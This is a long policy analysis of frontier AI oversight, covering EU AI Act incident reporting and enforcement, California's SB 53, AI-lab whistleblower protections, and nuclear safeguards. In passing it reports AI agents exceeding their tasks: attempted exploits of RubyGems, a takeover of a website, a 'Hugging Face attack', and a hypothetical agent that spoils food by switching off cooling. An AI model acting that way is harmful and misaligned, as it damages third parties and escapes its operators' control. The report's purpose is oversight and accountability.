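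Senate negotiators discussed both overriding state AI laws and making companies responsible for safe design. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would let the federal government stop a model's release.

Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, wrote its own draft bill, which leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

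Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thought a federal standard and tougher oversight had become possible. If Congress reaches a compromise that suspends state laws before 2028 and doesn't require audits itself, no developer will have to undergo even the first audit under Illinois's law.

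## The European Union: model reports and the power to demand access

Unlike SB 53, the European Union's AI Act lets officials demand access to an advanced AI model and test it themselves. The Act became law in 2024 and covers many kinds of software, including general-purpose models, which have their own part of the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces that part through its AI Office. Developers have had to follow its rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

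### Which models and which duties

The act places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the most powerful capabilities and could spread widely, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the law firm Steptoe. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The imaginary cluster that needed 29 days to reach 10^26 would pass 10^25 in about three. The AI Office can exempt a model above the EU threshold, and the Commission can add one below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The power to add models partly answers the complaint that better algorithms make any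 fixed number out of date, although officials first have to learn about the efficient model.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

- notify the Commission
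- test the model, including with deliberate attacks on it
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model against theft and tampering

Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's FAQ on its enforcement powers. If Larkfield planned to sell its model in Europe, it would have to tell the Commission about a training run that it could keep from California, but it could keep its technical documentation until officials asked for it.

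### The Code of Practice

Article 55, which contains most of the extra duties, requires tests that reflect the state of the art but does not specify who should run them or how long they should take. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in such details. Independent experts drafted it, including Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the 2023 proposal on regulatory visibility. The Code is voluntary, but companies can rely on it to show that they comply with the act.

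The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and share it with the AI Office. The framework must address the four dangers that OpenAI later promised to rate: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The company must then send the AI Office a model report before it puts the model on the market. The report covers the model's characteristics, the company's assessment of systemic risks and what the company has done about them, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The public sees much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risks, but they need not do so for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". The Code relies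 more on officials than California does, and less on readers such as the Midas Project.

Outside evaluators must also test each new model, with the same exception for similarly safe ones. Kodama and Chen list what the evaluators may need, including versions of the model with few safeguards and the model's written reasoning. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days, while some testers told Axios they had only a few days. But the company chooses the evaluators, as it does in Illinois.

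### Who signed, and what the others must show

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign any of it, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", ITPro reported.

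Meta still has to obey the act. A company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission's guidelines, quoted by Kodama and Chen, suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with those in the Code. The guidelines also warn that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models than signatories do, because the AI Office will understand less about what the company does.

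### Property damage without injury

Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and releases its model in Europe in August. On September 1, a Dutch logistics company's agent running on the model switches off the cooling in a warehouse, and €6 million of frozen food spoils. Nobody is hurt. Larkfield learns on September 7 that its model gave the command.

Larkfield first has to decide whether this was a serious incident. The act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to serious harm to property, but it sets no monetary threshold. Under draft Commission guidance for a different category, high-risk AI systems, seriousness depends on the significance of the damaged property and the permanence of the damage, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). By that standard, €6 million of ruined food almost certainly qualifies and a ruined laptop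 almost certainly doesn't, but a developer would have to use its judgment about a €50,000 loss.

The Code's deadline depends on the type of harm. The last column gives Larkfield's final day to send a first report, counted from September 7.

| Harm | Deadline under the Code | Larkfield's last day |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | September 9 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | September 12 |
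| Death of a person | 10 days | September 17 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | September 22 |

The spoiled food falls in the last row. If the same command had also cut the power to a hospital, Larkfield would have had only two days to report. If Larkfield hadn't signed the Code, it would have no fixed deadline, but the act would still require it to report "without undue delay".

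Until Larkfield resolves the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks, so the next would be due by October 20. If it resolves the incident on October 30, it has until December 29 to send a final report, which must include the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. Under SB 53, Larkfield probably would not have to report the spoiled food.

The customer saw the damage six days before Larkfield knew about its model's role. The Code is meant to shorten this gap by making companies tell their customers how to report incidents. To make reporting less frightening, the Commission also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

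Unlike SB 53, the row on cybersecurity covers stolen weights even if nobody has been hurt. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that it has to report a theft only once it leads to one of the harms in the definition.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office's FAQ describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the office's first tool of choice. The office held them throughout the year before it could enforce the rules. If the dialogues are not enough, it can use its formal powers.

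Article 91 of the act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials could use this power to obtain the ticket in which Larkfield's engineer described the missing activity log, if they thought to ask about monitoring failures.

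If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member countries. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, and can appoint outside experts to do the work.

The act mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface that lets software use a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies that officials may also ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the company's employees can reach. They may require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, because the company could otherwise see the tests and prepare its next model for them.

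When the Commission judges an outside expert's independence, the regulation also requires it to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert, which is probably the only workable approach while so few people can test frontier models.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company reduce a risk, restrict the sale of a model, or withdraw or recall it. If the danger is urgent and the company appears to have broken the law, the regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping the model off the market.

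Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €2 billion in turnover could owe up to €60 million, far above California's maximum for a violation. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access or giving a misleading answer, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. It must first give the company at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

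None of this changed when the EU amended the act in 2026. The amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

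### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were more substantial than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

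Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how the companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, and how much access they give outside evaluators. Virkkunen would not name the companies, but said some did not get a request because officials had already been in close contact with them. Officials also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect another, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

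In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed the report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. These topics closely match the August questions, so the requests may be the same ones rather than a second round. As of early December, requests for information were the only publicly known use of the new powers, and the AI Office had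 not announced any model evaluations.

Incident reports have been patchier. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face, although Cal OES had decided that it did not need to be reported in California. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that the attack was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

Other incidents have already gone unreported. In September, independent researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI had also not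 reported its agents' takeover of the German website the same month.

Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. That reading has some basis, because the act's definition depends on harm and a failed attack may cause none, though a regulator would still want to hear about such an attack. In November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report after such events, even though the EU's reporting duty was already more than a year old.

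### Burden and uncertainty

Companies object that the rules are too demanding. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* found that the Code imposes extensive obligations and that its instructions on compliance and audit may conflict with how companies already work. It also found the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

The European Commission replies in its *General FAQ* that its approach lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. The heavier duties fall on a small number of companies, which already write safety frameworks and hire outside testers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, saw the safety chapter as a minimum standard that might shape expectations in other countries. If it does, companies will be able to reuse much of their EU compliance work elsewhere.

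The complaint about unclear criteria is more persuasive. Careful companies may report too much and careless ones too little, and the RubyGems case shows how a developer can have a fairly good excuse for not filing a report. The Commission could fix much of this by publishing a page of examples.

### Thirty-six people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pour Demain, in a report described by Lawfare, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

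The act makes up for some of this shortage by letting officials appoint outside experts, and the Code makes companies assemble much of the evidence themselves. The office has also hired a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. But someone still has to read the model reports, and a small team will find it hard to notice what a long, competent report leaves out.

More staff would not help with every problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argued that the office depends on definitions that the companies partly write. A developer decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and doesn't have to report these as choices. Martino Lena proposed a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make companies disclose what they chose without restricting their options. An official could then see, for example,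 that Larkfield had stopped testing after two weeks while a competitor continued for two months.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies another weakness in the EU rules, which do not require an independent investigation after an incident. The AI Office could evaluate the model involved, but this would not explain why, for example, staff ignored an alert. To find out, officials would have to rely on documents and the company's answers, or on an employee who used the office's whistleblower tool.

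### Models that never reach Europe

The largest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally, outside the EU. The act regulates models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market. The research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack could fall under that exclusion. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the summer's incidents at all.

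The Commission can answer part of the objection. According to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. Larkfield therefore could not avoid the act by arguing that its engineers in Paris use a model only to write the company's own code. Article 55 also covers risks that arise during development, so once Larkfield sells a model in Europe, officials can ask what happened while the company was building it.

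EU officials have far fewer ways to learn about a model that Larkfield keeps in California and never offers to Europeans. The model report is due before a sale, so this model would have no report. An official who suspected that the model existed could ask about it in connection with Larkfield's other products, but Larkfield could reply that the law does not cover it.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, according to Martino Lena. A team could see a model months before anyone decided whether to sell it. But the EU's only authority over a laboratory in San Francisco comes from the conditions it can set for selling in Europe, so a company would accept a team only if it valued its European customers more than its privacy.

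## Whistleblowers at AI labs: OpenAI's exit agreements and the laws that followed

A frontier developer's staff can see models that the company never sells and regulators never hear about, but their contracts may stop them from telling anyone. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticizing the company. According to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the Vox reporter, Kelsey Piper, had seen the agreement and wrote that even acknowledging its existence would violate it.

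Employees who refused to sign the exit agreement risked losing their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused anyway. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still had to keep the confidentiality promises he had made when he joined, but he was free to criticize OpenAI.

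Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents signed by Altman and other executives suggested he had known. His signature doesn't prove that he read the clause. But the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees could not know that it wouldn't.

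Within days, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, NBC Los Angeles reported. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other, according to Quartz.

The law had not forced OpenAI to do any of this. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American courts usually let adults sign away their rights. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the employee has to risk breaking the agreement before finding out whether a judge will enforce it.

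### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signers argued that until governments could oversee AI companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them accountable. They asked companies to promise four things:

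- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last promise is the hardest for a company to make. The signers accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, if one exists, but they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

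Other OpenAI whistleblowers, who stayed anonymous, filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and restricts agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. In a letter dated July 1, they asked the SEC's chair to enforce those rules aggressively, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

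Whistleblower Network News reported that the letter listed at least four violations. Among them, OpenAI had allegedly required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the payments Congress created to reward tips. The consent rule would matter most to a regulator, because employees would have to alert the company before they could give officials confidential information.

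OpenAI disputed this. A spokesperson said its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, according to Legal Dive, and the company said it had never tried to stop disclosures to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, still wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024).

Relying on securities law was clever, but it was of limited use to AI whistleblowers. The SEC protects people who report securities violations, and a company can build a dangerous model without misleading investors.

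### Dangers that break no law

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railroads and food, so AI employees depend mostly on state law. LawAI considers California Labor Code section 1102.5 the most important state law for them, because most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California.

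Section 1102.5 prohibits employers from punishing any employee in the state for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is a violation of federal, state or local law. The protection covers reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, as well as testimony before a public body holding an inquiry.

Section 1102.5 does not cover contractors or reports to journalists. It also does not cover reports of dangerous but legal conduct, which is a serious omission for AI. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its tests show that, with a little jailbreaking, the model can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. Unless some law prohibits the release, the section does not protect a tester who warns the government.

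Other states offer broader protection. An Illinois statute protects any employee who warns about an employer's activity in the good-faith belief that it poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York uses a similar standard. California, where most of the relevant people work, was therefore the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws that did not already protect such warnings in every industry.

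Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity might not protect the tester in LawAI's example, who might need to reveal secret test results to explain the danger.

### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53 fills part of this gap by creating new legal duties, and any employee can now report a breach of them under section 1102.5. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this the act's major success. An employee can tell the attorney general that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, misled the public about a catastrophic risk, or ignored its own safety framework. For instance, someone at OpenAI who knew whether the company had assigned the risk tiers it promised could have settled much of the dispute with the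 Midas Project. The law would have protected them if they reasonably believed their report showed a breach.

The act also protects some employees who report a danger even when the company has broken no law. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* limits this protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, applies here too.

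It is unclear exactly which employees SB 53 covers, and a court may have to decide. The law's employee provisions define a critical safety incident slightly more broadly than its company reporting rules do. They include theft of model weights that causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. LawAI noted that anyone in information security is in some sense responsible for preventing such thefts, so a broad reading could cover a large share of the staff. A narrow reading might cover only safety staff who work on catastrophic risk.

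Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. "Federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list also omits Cal OES, even though it receives the companies' own reports. Suppose Larkfield reports a low risk in its quarterly summary to Cal OES, and one of its evaluators tells the attorney general that the risk is high. The two accounts might never be compared unless the attorney general forwards the evaluator's report to Cal OES, which the act permits but does not require.

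SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. Confidentiality is less certain after that. LawAI also criticized the lack of any guarantee of confidentiality for reports to the state, which is partly wrong for people who call the hotline.

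Large developers must set up an internal process for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The process is useful at a company like Larkfield, where one manager could label a missing activity log an ordinary bug without anyone more senior hearing of it.

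An employee can use the internal process with a good-faith belief, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if their name gets out. The act doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, which could be easy because a safety team may have only a dozen people.

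### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. If Larkfield dismissed an evaluator three weeks after a report and blamed budget cuts, a list of planned dismissals from before the report would help its case a lot.

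A judge can also issue a temporary order, for example to halt the dismissal, if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins may recover attorney's fees.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticized SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages and for not voiding agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. Employees can still use remedies in other California laws, and LawAI expected a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages.

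The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Employees have far more to lose. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. It also points out that many AI workers in the United States are foreigners whose visas depend on their jobs, so a dismissal could force them to leave the country before their case is heard.

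SB 53 fixed the problem that started the debate. An early draft barred company rules and policies against whistleblowing but, as LawAI warned, did not mention individual contracts. The final act covers them. A frontier developer in California can no longer use an exit agreement to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, though it could still try to stop that person from talking to a newspaper.

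### Three people at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's tests show that a new model can give expert help with making a pathogen once a user gets around its safeguards. Managers decide to release it, and nothing in the company's framework forbids this. Three people object: a staff evaluator who ran the tests, a staff engineer who maintains the training software, and a contractor hired for six months to attack the safeguards.

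In a second version of the story, Larkfield also falsely states in a published transparency report that the tests found no such ability. Larkfield has now broken SB 53, which makes a large difference to the engineer.

| | Warns the attorney general about the danger | Reports the false statement | Has a right to the anonymous internal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | Protected | Protected | Yes |
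| Engineer outside the safety team | Probably not protected | Protected | Unclear |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected | No |

Larkfield could claim that even the evaluator's internal warning was ordinary work and not whistleblowing, because it pays the evaluator to find dangers. Ganz and Koch noted that state laws do not consistently protect "duty speech", meaning statements that are part of someone's job. A call to the attorney general would be harder to describe as part of the job.

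The engineer could argue that maintaining the training software is covered work because it includes protecting the model against theft or tampering. It would be safer to find a breach of the law to report, or to persuade the evaluator to report the danger. But if no law has been broken, SB 53 doesn't clearly protect the engineer even for talking to the evaluator.

The contractor has the weakest position, although companies often use contractors for this kind of testing. LawAI thought someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but six months probably isn't long enough. The contractor could still use the state's public portal for incidents, but Cal OES doesn't have to read reports from the public, and Larkfield could end the contract.

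The threshold can leave all three unprotected. If the model instead gave excellent instructions for conventional bombs, the danger would fall outside SB 53's list, no matter how many people might die. The act also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, even huge ones. If any of the three went to a journalist, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would expressly protect them.

A protected warning may not achieve much either. LawAI pointed out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if a company has broken no law. But the state would at least know about the model, which it would not learn about from Larkfield.

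### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as every employee. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, limited protection to "covered employees," San Francisco Public Press reported. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, would not tell the newspaper which organizations had taken part.

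The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said the change threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, objected that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk would do enough damage. The 2025 California Report on frontier AI, which Wiener said was the basis for the bill, had recommended broader coverage. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads already protect contractors.

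A covered employee may report a catastrophic danger before any harm occurs, and needs only reasonable cause to believe in it. The newspaper was therefore too harsh on the law when it reported that employees generally have no protection until somebody has been hurt, except when they predict a catastrophe. It confused the list of critical safety incidents, which helps define who is covered, with what those people may report. Rosenberg's objection is still a good one, because an engineer can reasonably believe that a model is dangerous without knowing whether it might kill 30 people or 300.

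The first argument for narrow coverage is that it protects trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies. LawAI gave the extreme example of a law that protected every disclosure about frontier models, which would let a company hire a competitor's employee to learn the competitor's secrets. LawAI also saw an advantage in limiting danger reports to people who assess such risks, because their reports are likely to be better informed.

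These are strong reasons to limit where people can report, but weaker reasons to limit who can report, since a contractor who tells only the attorney general has revealed nothing to a competitor. The state could receive more weak reports, but it has a hotline and can discard them.

*More on SB 53*, a blog post from before the final vote, warned of a different problem, which it called a "layoff shield". An employee who expected to be laid off could file a weak claim, quickly get an injunction, and block the dismissal for months. The worry is reasonable because, although SB 53 lets a company dismiss someone for unrelated conduct while an injunction is in force, a layoff to save money isn't based on conduct. The post suggested requiring initial evidence linking the report to the dismissal, which would deal with most of the problem.

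It also predicted that the quarterly briefings for directors would give lawyers records to use in suing the company, and that companies would respond with box-checking. They may well do so, but the records also make it harder for a director to ignore a warning and later claim not to have known about it.

### Congress and Europe

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues noted that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe.

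In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment had not reached a vote as of August 20. The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

| | Who is protected | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | A violation of federal, state or local law | In force |
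| SB 53's added protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53's duties | In force |
| Grassley and Coons amendment | AI employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | Not passed as of August 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | People who report a potential breach | A breach of EU law | In force |

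The Hugging Face attack shows why the choice of standard matters. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned the government on July 6 that the hacking tests were unsafe to resume. SB 53 would have protected the warning only if the law covered the employee and the employee could reasonably foresee a catastrophe, and the attack was far from catastrophic. Under the federal proposal, a specific danger that agents would break into outside computers might have been enough to protect the warning.

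According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the EU's 2019 directive protects anyone who raises a potential breach of EU law. Ganz and Koch write that recipients must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. SB 53 makes large developers send monthly updates about internal reports, but sets no deadline for the attorney general to reply. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives, which would be valuable in San Francisco because, as LawAI observed, both members of a couple there often work in AI.

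Like section 1102.5, the European rule protects only reports about breaches of law. In practice it probably covers much more than section 1102.5, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks. If Larkfield sold its pathogen-capable model in Europe with weak safeguards, the release could be a breach, so an employee who reported it would not need a separate rule protecting reports of lawful dangers.

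The AI Office launched a secure online tool for such reports in late 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but would probably have to rely on American law for protection if Larkfield found out and fired them. Section 1102.5 would be little help, since it covers only violations of American law.

### What the companies promise

Companies can protect people the law doesn't cover. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. Transformer found the policy quite general, with little detail about how the company would protect people who used it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if the person who made the report later sued.

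In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was nonetheless the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Karl Koch founded to support employees who raise concerns. By the end of the year Anthropic was about to publish its own, Transformer reported. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would follow. Another company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign urging companies to publish their policies.

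A policy is also less useful if staff think the company punishes critics. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denied discriminating, and the public evidence does not show who is right.

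The case shows how much a whistleblower's legal protection depends on the subject of the complaint. California law presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, so the timing could have helped her. But she would first have had to show that her report was protected. A child-safety problem in a chatbot is very unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would probably have needed to identify a law that the product broke.

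Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical book about the company. Meta staff denounced the book on social media, and Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting it. Her complaints were not mainly about AI safety, but an AI company could use the same kind of clause. The federal proposals would stop companies from forcing whistleblowers' retaliation claims into arbitration, but SB 53 does not.

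### Do employees use the channels?

There is very little evidence about how employees of frontier AI companies view internal reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and reported that many did not know about, understand or trust their employer's channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the process worked, and another expected using it to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. These interviews can't show how common such views are, because AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to it.

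Ganz and Koch cite figures from other industries showing that whistleblowers uncovered 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. Fraud is probably easier to recognize than a dangerous model, though. An accountant knows that a false invoice is wrong, but OpenAI staff let a test continue after they saw their agents using an improvised message board.

Companies could publish how many reports their internal channels receive and how each was resolved. Koch has asked them to, but OpenAI had not committed to it by late 2025. SB 53 should at least make more people aware of their rights, since it requires developers to either display a notice at work or send one to every covered employee each year.

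California's attorney general is due to release the first official count of whistleblower reports, as anonymized totals, in January 2027. The count must include reports that covered employees make under SB 53's special provisions, but it doesn't have to include any others. If Larkfield's engineer reported a false safety statement under section 1102.5, the attorney general could investigate the report and still leave it out of the total.

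## Nuclear regulation: counting material and stationing inspectors

For decades, nuclear regulators have combined compulsory reports, inspections and whistleblower protections, and investigators have studied their failures closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to prevent accidents at American reactors.

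### What countries declare and inspectors check

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. These checks are called safeguards.

A country first sends the agency the design of each facility. The agency uses it to divide the site into "material balance areas", zones where all material that enters, leaves or stays can be measured. The operator keeps the accounts and periodically takes inventory, and the national authority reports the results to the agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also check the operator's instruments, for instance by having the operator measure a standard supplied by the agency.

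At most reactors, inspectors can count the fuel. It arrives and leaves as solid assemblies, so the stock should match the accounts exactly. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, is much harder to check because the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes, and some always sticks to the equipment or ends up in waste.

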